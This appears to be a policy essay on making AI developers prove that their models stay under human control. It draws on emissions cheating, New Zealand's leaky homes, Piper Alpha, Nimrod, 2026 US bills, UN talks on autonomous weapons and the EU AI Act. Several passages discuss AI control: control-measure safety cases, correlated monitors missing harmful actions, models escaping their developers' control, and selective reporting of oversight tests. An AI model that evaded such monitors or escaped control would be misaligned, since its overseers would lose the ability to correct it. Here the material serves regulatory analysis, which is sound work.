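After the truck case, the EPA moved part of the testing onto the road. Under a rule published in 2005, manufacturers test trucks in ordinary service with portable instruments, so a truck whose software controls emissions only in the laboratory is much less likely to pass. But these tests still missed some kinds of driving. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that when a truck idles or crawls through traffic, its exhaust can cool below the roughly 200°C that the pollution controls need, and emissions rise sharply. The federal laboratory test left out such driving until the EPA adopted a test for it in 2022, more than twenty years after the first scandal.

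That last failure can happen without cheating, because an engine designed honestly to meet the test could still pollute heavily in a city. Regulators should therefore treat tests that differ from ordinary use and products that detect tests as separate problems. Testing under a wider range of conditions helps with the first problem, but the second requires tests that the product cannot distinguish from normal use. Such tests are also difficult to design for some AI models (see *How a developer could show that oversight works*).

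### New Zealand's leaking homes

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. The code required, for example, that roofs and walls keep out water that could cause damp or damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that a different one would perform as well.

Many builders chose a fashionable style with flat, plaster-like walls and roofs with little or no overhang. They often fixed the cladding directly to the timber frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. During the same decade, changes to the timber standard allowed builders to use framing that had not been chemically treated against rot. Rain got in through small cracks around windows and joints, stayed inside the walls, and rotted the frames.

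Nobody noticed for years because the damage was inside the walls. When an inspector approved a new house, it was dry and the timber behind the cladding was still sound. Owners found out only when they saw stains, mould or soft floors. By then builders had put up thousands more houses the same way, because they had seen no sign of a problem. Some of the private certifiers who approved the work also competed for builders' business, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

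*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the problem would cost 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. The number of affected buildings is uncertain. PricewaterhouseCoopers' central estimate was about 42,000 homes, and Coglianese's figure of up to nearly 90,000 is the top of the range.

Unlike the paper mills' limits, the code set a result that nobody could check in time. An inspector can measure chloroform in waste water on the day of a visit, but the officials who approved these houses had to judge a prediction that the walls would stay dry for fifteen years. This was much like judging a management plan, and they had little experience of the new designs to go on.

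Performance-based rules may not have been the only cause of New Zealand's leaky homes. Vancouver and the surrounding area had a similar crisis with leaking blocks of flats in the 1980s and 1990s, under a largely prescriptive Canadian code. New materials, a wet climate and careless building can lead to leaks under either kind of rule. New Zealand's government seems to have concluded roughly the same. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the regime that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative. The officially accepted designs came to include treated timber and, for riskier houses, a drained gap behind the cladding.

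### How far better tests help

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese's summary of his longer article, describes four problems with these standards. They don't prevent legal battles, as the Supreme Beef case illustrates. Firms can cheat, or they can meet the literal terms of the test in whatever way suits them. Regulators can also focus on a single goal and overlook what firms sacrifice to reach it.

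American rules on medicine bottles are an example of that last problem. Regulators first required caps that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some left the caps off, which put children at more risk of poisoning. Air bags had a similar history. The original test used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it killed some children and smaller adults in minor crashes.

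Regulators improved the test in both cases, so caps now have to resist children and open for adults, and air bags have to pass with dummies of several sizes. Coglianese therefore wants regulators to look for these problems in advance and keep watching how firms respond, rather than give up on performance standards. His examples support him, but people were hurt before anyone knew what the tests had left out.

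When a product's software can detect a laboratory test, adding more conditions to that test may achieve little, because the manufacturer can program the software to detect those too. Testing ordinary products in ordinary use, without warning, is more promising. It need not be expensive, since a university team exposed Volkswagen by testing two cars.

Harm that appears late is the hardest of these problems to solve with a test. A laboratory can speed up ageing by spraying a sample wall with water for weeks, but the sample may lack the badly sealed window that lets rain into a real house. Regulators can instead prescribe the parts of a design that matter, as New Zealand did with treated timber, but only after experience has shown which parts those are.

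A law can also hold the builder responsible long enough for the damage to appear. New Zealand barred most claims made more than ten years after the work, and some owners discovered the rot too late. Others sued in time but found that the developer had set up a company for that one project and closed it after selling the houses. The local council that had approved the work was often the only defendant left with any money.

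## Making the developer carry the burden of proof

New Zealand's councils had to say whether a wall would stay dry before anyone could know. An official reviewing a new AI model would be in a similar position, so lawmakers have to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is incomplete. The third premise, that developers know more than regulators, is the usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It justifies part of that burden, but whether the rest is justified depends on how serious a mistake would be.

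### Four parts of the burden

The burden of proof combines four rules, which a legislature can set separately. Suppose a developer says that its staff can halt an AI agent within a minute. The first rule determines who must produce evidence, such as the results of timed drills, and the second determines who must persuade the decision-maker that the evidence proves the claim. The third sets the standard of proof, which might be "more likely than not" or something much stricter. The fourth sets the default, which determines whether the agent goes on sale if the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

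What happens when a regulator doesn't act can matter as much as the evidence a developer must provide. Under an American law of 1938, a drug company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, had to keep finding the application incomplete, because each new submission started another 60-day period. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the agency's approval. Congress began requiring proof that a drug works at the same time, but the approval rule by itself means that an overworked reviewer now delays a drug instead of letting it through.

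Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence. They can run drills on a model months before an agency has heard of it, and they already hold the logs. Their knowledge is also a reason to make them persuade the regulator, since a developer could win by saying little if the regulator had to prove its case. A developer that has to persuade gains nothing by holding back good results, so officials can treat a missing result as a bad sign.

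The argument that developers should carry the burden because they know more is weaker on questions they can't answer any better than others, such as how a model will behave after millions of people have used it. On those questions, the burden can still be justified because developers profit from the release and can pay for the research. Neither argument helps a legislature choose the standard or the default.

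### When the evidence cannot settle the question

Suppose that releasing a model brings society a benefit of 1, in whatever units, and carries a probability p of a loss of 500. Then:

expected value of release = 1 − 500 × p

The release is worth allowing only if the risk, p, is below 1/500, or 0.2%. The expected value is +0.5 at a risk of 0.1% and −4 at a risk of 1%.

If the evidence cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, the default decides. Refusing a model whose risk is really 0.1% wastes 0.5, while allowing one whose risk is really 1% costs 4, which is eight times as much. Let q be the official's confidence that the lower figure is right. Allowing the release makes sense only if:

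q × 0.5 > (1 − q) × 4

This works out at q above 8/9, or about 89%. "More likely than not" would be far too weak a standard here.

If the possible loss is 50 instead of 500, the release is worth 0.95 at the lower risk and 0.5 at the higher one, so the official can allow it without knowing which risk estimate is right. A strict burden of proof therefore suits releases that could do enormous damage but would be a mistake for most software.

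Experience alone is unlikely to provide the missing evidence. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.2%, an official would need to see about 1,500 similar releases without a disaster, and no developer has made that many.

The example also gives a reason not to leave the decision to the developer. If a company received the whole benefit but would pay only 50 of the 500, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, it would gain on average from any release with a risk below 2%, ten times the level at which society starts to lose. The true size of the loss is unknown, however, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about it as much as about its probability.

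### Piper Alpha

Offshore oil operators in Britain have carried a similar burden since the 1990s. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The platform's internal walls could hold back a fire but not a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline while Piper Alpha burned. The disaster killed 167 people.

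The operator's permit system should have warned the night shift about the valve, but workers did not follow it closely. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators prepare a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore safety after the disaster, the resulting regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

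A safety case had to cover everything that could cause a major accident on that installation. The operator then had to show that it had made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that any further precaution would cost far more than it was worth. After 30 November 1995, no existing installation could operate without an accepted case. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. OPERATORS COMPLETE SAFETY IMPROVEMENTS* (1995) reports that, by the industry's figure, meeting the new offshore rules cost £5 billion for 219 installations, or about £23 million each. Some of that paid for major engineering work on older platforms.

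In practice, HSE could not refuse safety cases as freely as the regulations allowed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, operators could not finish all the necessary improvements in time, so HSE accepted many safety cases on the basis of a continuing programme of work. The alternative, shutting down a large part of the country's oil production, would have been drastic. An AI regulator could face similar pressure if it applied a new rule to models that millions of people already used.

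It is harder to establish how much safer the regulations made the North Sea. Acheampong and colleagues called the earlier evidence scanty and used regression analysis to study safety outcomes from 1995 to 2011. Energy Voice reports that they found the safety case rules reduced oil and gas releases by an average of 3.2% a year, after allowing for the age and type of each installation. That compounds to a fall of about 40% over 16 years.

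Counting leaks makes sense because Piper Alpha began with one. But the data start in the year by which every installation had to have a safety case, so the study has no earlier period or exempt British platforms for comparison. Better equipment or growing experience could explain part of the trend.

Supporters of the rules also point out that the British North Sea had no comparable disaster after 1988. This is weak evidence, because such disasters were already rare. If one happened every 25 years on average without the reforms, the industry would still have had about a 40% chance of going 22 years without one.

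After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a US presidential commission recommended an approach similar to Britain's. It described Norway's version as "shifting the burden of demonstrating safety to the operator" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, *The spill report—2*). Steinzor (2011) opposed the idea in *Lessons from the North Sea*, arguing that American regulators lacked the staff to make it work and that Britain accepted too much risk. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group she led at the time, objected to a British limit that tolerated a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers, and to a rule that operators need spend no more than £1 million per life saved. Under that rule, an operator could leave out a £3 million blast wall that would save one life.

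That last complaint is about the standard of proof, and a government could set a stricter limit while keeping the British procedure. A shortage of staff is more serious, because if officials cannot find the weak points in a long technical argument, the operator can satisfy them just by producing a document. Hazards, a British workplace safety magazine, quotes the chair of a parliamentary committee warning oil companies about "cut-and-paste oil spill response plans". Those plans are separate from safety cases, but the companies wrote them for much the same reason.

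### Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane based on a 1940s airliner design. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment where it touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers had added the pipes and the refuelling equipment in stages, and for decades no one recognised that the combination was dangerous.

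The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger and that this one was a paper exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

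All four parts of the burden existed on paper. BAE produced the evidence and had to persuade a team at the Ministry of Defence. But that team also had to keep the fleet flying and wanted the project closed. The default was also the reverse of the offshore one, because the aircraft were already in service and would stay there unless somebody found a reason to ground them. A refusal would have been embarrassing and expensive for everyone involved.

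Neither one crash nor a period without major accidents in the North Sea is enough to establish how well safety cases usually work. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but he recommended making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

### Safety cases and approval for AI

The affirmative safety proposal by Wasil and colleagues depends on the risk limit a regulator sets for each kind of catastrophe. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. By the earlier example's arithmetic, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right if the loss would be 100,000 times the benefit. The regulator must also specify whether the limit applies to, say, each release or each year. If it applies to each release and companies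 make 50 releases a year, the yearly risk could reach 1 in 2,000.

This approach is partly modeled on nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its backup each fail on one start in 100, both will fail on one start in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. An AI developer might have two monitoring programs that each miss one harmful action in 100. But if it built both on the same model, an action that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the two together could still miss close to one in 100.

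Wasil and colleagues would therefore accept evidence beyond test results. It includes what researchers can learn about a model's internal workings and how the developer trained it, as well as the company's security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain how a developer could organise all this into an argument. The developer first describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people who review flagged outputs. It then names specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers, instead of claiming vaguely that nothing terrible will happen. It argues that those outcomes are unlikely to result from any part of the system alone or from the parts working together. The paper's example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a fixed period, after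 which the developer has to make its case again.

The developer can use four kinds of argument. It can try to show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model reliably behaves as intended. For very advanced systems, it might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. The argument from control measures is the closest to demonstrated oversight. For this argument, the developer assumes that the model and its users will try their best to do harm, and a team of testers tries to get past the safeguards.

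A developer could succeed with the argument from weakness even if nobody watched the model. Requiring proof of oversight in every case would therefore be stricter than requiring a safety case, at least for weaker models. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need the control argument as models become more capable. They rate 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. Some AI companies have since published their own safety arguments, which are discussed in *How a developer could show that oversight works*.

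Someone must decide whether to accept a safety case, and governments have two established ways to do this. Under drug-style approval, officials judge each product, while under licensing they judge the company and can then let it release several products. Licensing is quicker and suits a duty that depends on trained staff and working procedures, but a well-run company can still build a model that its procedures cannot handle. Aviation regulators use both, certifying aircraft designs and airlines separately.

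### Two American texts from autumn 2026

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would put the burden of proof on developers. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that, after a pause, advanced AI systems would need federal approval before deployment. Stan adds that any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, so the bill combines approval with licensing. The bill's ban on superintelligence would remain whatever evidence of control a developer offered. In their summary, Sanders and Casar promise "clear rules and model review processes" but leave the new department to decide what a developer must prove.

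Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating a very different draft in Congress. Politico published it in October, and the company confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, they would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) explains that the first suspension would last 45 days.

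| | UK offshore rules | Sanders and Casar bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who produces evidence** | The operator | For the new department to decide | Evaluators whom the developer may pay, and Commerce |
| **Who must persuade** | The operator must persuade HSE | The developer must persuade the department | Commerce must persuade a court |
| **Standard** | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | For the new department to decide | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
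| **If the proof fails** | The platform cannot operate | The company cannot deploy the model | The model stays available |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Much of the restriction comes from the word "imminent". In the earlier example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500 should not be on the market. But a judge might well find that a 1% chance, spread over the coming year, is not an imminent risk, and the model would then stay available.

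Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes further obstacles for the government. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

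Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the complaint that the draft demands too much of Commerce. He wrote that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model can be abused, but that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the arrangement to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison because those dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer has had a hearing, and he would have officials suspend the model first and argue the case afterwards.

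Anthropic had recently experienced the abuse Cimino had in mind. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to require a licence for foreign nationals to use two of Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. According to Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The piece considers licensing by improvised order worse than a formal system of approval. A developer facing such an order doesn't know what it has to prove, or to what standard. Defining the burden in a statute would protect companies as well as the public, and a right of appeal to a court could protect companies without making the government prove the danger first.

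*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, takes a middle course by licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register but lets them certify themselves. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have federal officials test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the government would do some of the work of producing evidence.

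The Sanders and Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what kind of AI law will follow.

### Objections and replies

Dean Ball objects that nobody can prove a negative. That objection applies to any rule that demands certainty, but the AI proposals ask only for a probability below a limit, and tests with planted faults can help support a developer's claim to meet it. This answers only part of the objection, because at a limit of 1 in 100,000 tests can contribute very little directly, and the final figure will be mostly expert judgement. If the experts disagree by a factor of ten, as in the earlier example, no honest developer can meet a strict standard. The burden of proof then works as a ban until better evidence exists,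 and supporters should admit this. A ban may still be right if the possible loss is large enough.

Requiring approval may also favour large companies. A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* warns that it would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power with regulators. The cost of preparing a case is largely fixed. A cost of $20 million, for example, would add 2% to a $1 billion project but 20% to a $100 million one. The largest firms would also have the most staff to send to meetings about what counts as good evidence.

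A legislature can limit this effect by narrowing the law's scope. The FRONTIER Act limits continuing assessment by a licensed verifier to developers with $5 billion in revenue or $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies meet this threshold. The threshold could miss small companies with powerful models, and the cost of assessment would still discourage a company about to cross it.

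Delaying approval can also harm people. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can't help hospitals while it waits for approval, and attackers may exploit those flaws in the meantime. Officials are likely to underrate this harm because the public can identify the victims of a bad release but seldom the people a delayed model would have helped. Developers in countries without such a rule would also keep working.

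The earlier example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the official thinks the two risk figures equally likely. Releasing at once has an expected value of −1.75, and refusing for good has a value of 0. Suppose also that three more months of testing would reveal the true risk but lose a tenth of the benefit. If the risk turns out to be 0.1%, the release is still worth 0.4, and if it is 1%, the official refuses. The average is 0.2, so waiting is the best of the three choices. If the testing would reveal nothing, it would only waste time. A regulator that asks for more evidence should therefore be able to say what result would change its decision. It could also allow a limited release to a few closely watched customers, which brings some of the benefit early and produces evidence.

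A developer that produces the evidence can also choose which results to submit. Suppose a company's monitoring staff catch 80% of planted faults on average and the regulator requires 90%. In a test with 50 faults, the staff have about a 5% chance of reaching 90% by luck. If the company runs 20 such tests and submits only the best one, the chance rises to about 63%, without any false numbers in the submission.

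Drug regulators reduce this problem by making companies register many trials before they start, so that missing results are noticeable. An AI regulator could require the same for tests of oversight. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the regulator review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, so that someone argues the other side, as in court. Haddon-Cave used the term differently, because he wanted the manufacturer itself to write more skeptically. Writing a useful risk case requires access to the evidence, but Steinzor complained of secrecy in Britain, where only the company, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could see a whole safety case.

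A developer that chooses its own evaluator can also choose a lenient one. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Even so, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors will compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and charging the developer for the work.

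Placing the burden of proof on developers removes one reason to avoid looking for faults, because a company has to test its model to get approval. Once the model is on sale, however, new tests can only put that approval at risk. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that auditors keep investigating after release and have the power to revoke approval if the original argument no longer holds.

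## What counts as meaningful human control

A developer can meet the burden of proof only if it knows what it has to prove. According to the second premise, it should have to prove that people keep control of the system, whatever its design. This helps lawmakers only if "human control" is easier to define than "AI". Diplomats have worked on almost the same problem since 2014, in United Nations talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

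### The weapons talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For years governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand the intent behind an order, which no existing weapon could do. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so any weapon with an off switch would have been exempt. A government could have accepted a ban under either definition without giving up any of its weapons.

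The British campaign group Article 36 put forward the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase offered a way around the dispute, because a treaty could require people to keep control over the use of force, whatever the machine was like. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own Defense Department directive. A commander can exercise judgment without keeping control, for example by carefully weighing the risks before launching a drone that nobody can call back.

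By December 2025 the negotiators had put both words into one phrase. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To make the phrase more specific, it said that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself. The weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Under these measures a commander might send a drone to attack tanks within a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with at most four strikes. The commander would exercise control through these limits, and nobody would approve each strike.

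In September 2026 the experts also agreed on a description of the technology. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The scope of this description is uncertain. In a network of sensors and computers, a different camera may find the target each time, so it may be impossible to say in advance which cameras are part of the weapon. The description also depends on human intervention, so to define the machine the experts had to partly decide what people have to do. In their December draft, for example, they had to specify that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator chose what kind of target it looks for.

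The measures on control fared worse. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to keep the detail in these measures in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A month later, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected (summarized briefly in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026)). A fuller summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* by 谭 (2026), adds that the two countries had the experts delete requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

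Governments therefore agreed on what the technology was while they were still reducing what human control required. Under the second premise, we would expect the reverse. But a government can easily accept a description when few duties depend on it, and the agreement might not have survived if the experts had attached a ban.

The treaty's review conference in November had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others leading the effort. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Red Cross wanted to go further than the experts' text by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others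 to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. If an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers for a day, a weapon with the bus on its target list could strike after the civilians are back on board.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding. The Swiss presidency defended this as a significant step forward.

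Russia reportedly objected to negotiating at all, and governments that don't want to be bound will find fault with any wording, so vague language doesn't mainly explain the result. A national parliament, which can pass a law by majority vote, might well have adopted the December measures. Those measures also had an advantage that a law on general-purpose AI would lack, because a commander can limit a weapon's target, area and mission.

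### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase. They derived two conditions for control over a machine from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The first condition, called tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a delivery drone's operators would want it to avoid a playground when children are there, it must do so. Nobody needs to be watching for this to count as control. Even a pilot steering the drone remotely would fail the condition if the camera were too poor to show the children.

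The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements, so an engineer who understands the drone but has no say in its use and a manager who has the authority but has never learned how the drone works do not satisfy the condition together.

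This account explains why a button is neither sufficient nor necessary for control, but it is much less useful to an inspector. The "relevant" reasons could be those of the developer, the customer or the people under the flight path, and these will sometimes conflict. An AI model could also respond perfectly to the reasons of a customer who is planning a fraud. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude the fraud by requiring moral reasons, but someone then has to decide which reasons are moral, and people disagree about that in harder cases.

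### Control, oversight and the overseer

An inspector can more easily establish when people act and what they are able to do. Manheim and Homewood use timing to distinguish control from oversight, which laws often treat as synonyms. They define control as operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. They define oversight as review after the event, or supervision at the level of policy and management. People can use oversight in this narrower sense to find and repair failures, and it gives firms a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent a failure only by leading to some form of control.

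A bank exercises control when it blocks a suspicious payment before the money leaves the account. Finding the fraud the next morning and reversing the payment is oversight, which may be good enough because the customer gets the money back. Reviewing a decision afterwards cannot replace control when the harm is irreversible, such as a death or the publication of a recipe for a weapon. Manheim and Homewood consider after-the-event methods insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI.

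The line between control and oversight depends partly on how a firm describes its system. When a worker removes faulty goods from a production line, the removal can be called control if the worker is considered part of the system, or oversight if the worker is considered an outside check on it. A law that demanded "control" could therefore lead firms to describe their systems differently just to comply. Manheim and Homewood want each firm to document who does what, which risk it addresses, under what conditions the method works and how it can fail. Officials could then examine that documentation whichever word the firm used.

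Their distinction creates a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer generally cannot oversee what others do with them, and users can remove their built-in limits by fine-tuning. Manheim and Homewood accept that releasing such a model can still be reasonable if the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. But that would justify releasing it without oversight, which a strict duty to demonstrate oversight would not allow.

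Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the person overseeing the system. They use "oversight" broadly, to include intervening while a system runs, and treat reducing risk as its main purpose. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does an objection that managers always ignore.
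- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a response, though perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide to act and carry it out, which requires being able to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible for what happens. The fourth, having the right intentions, helps with the gap in the second premise, since a criminal with an obedient model meets only the first three. A duty built on all four conditions would therefore require the developer, or someone else who wants to prevent the crime, to have some power over what the model does for its users.

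Knowledge is the condition that accounts agree on most. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. For a large AI model, knowledge is also the hardest condition to meet, because even the model's developers learn what it will do mainly by testing it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into a legal duty. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. The main duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. Those people must be able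 to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

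This duty was meant to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring. Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, it now applies from 2 August 2028.

Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 covers power and knowledge well. It is weaker on self-control, because a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it, and it hardly deals with intentions. Its most exact requirement applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. An inspector can easily check that two people confirmed the match, but if both trust the machine, they may make the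 same mistake.

Article 14 also requires less than demonstrated oversight. A provider must make effective oversight possible, but the article doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors. For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system.

### Four hard cases

A clerk in a benefits office has to sign off every decision a computer proposes, 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The screen shows the computer's answer but little of the applicant's file. In a year the clerk has never refused one. This record alone proves nothing, since a perfect clerk checking a perfect computer would also approve everything. Meaningful control depends on whether the clerk would notice a wrong decision, which is unlikely with so little time and information. Manheim and Homewood describe such an approval step as a "veneer" of human oversight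 on an automated process. Article 14 would apply, and the provider could satisfy much of it with a clear screen, a good manual and an override button. Whether the oversight was real would then depend on the office, which sets the clerk's caseload.

The safety driver in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had the power to intervene, because the brake worked. The failures were in knowledge and attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber, the developer, had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had designed that system to warn the driver only once the system could no longer avoid a collision, and the alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The board named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause,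 but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

Nobody had meaningful control of that car under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, because the car's behaviour did not respond to an obvious reason to brake. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control. Uber would have met a duty that only required a human in the driver's seat, and that human could then be blamed for the crash.

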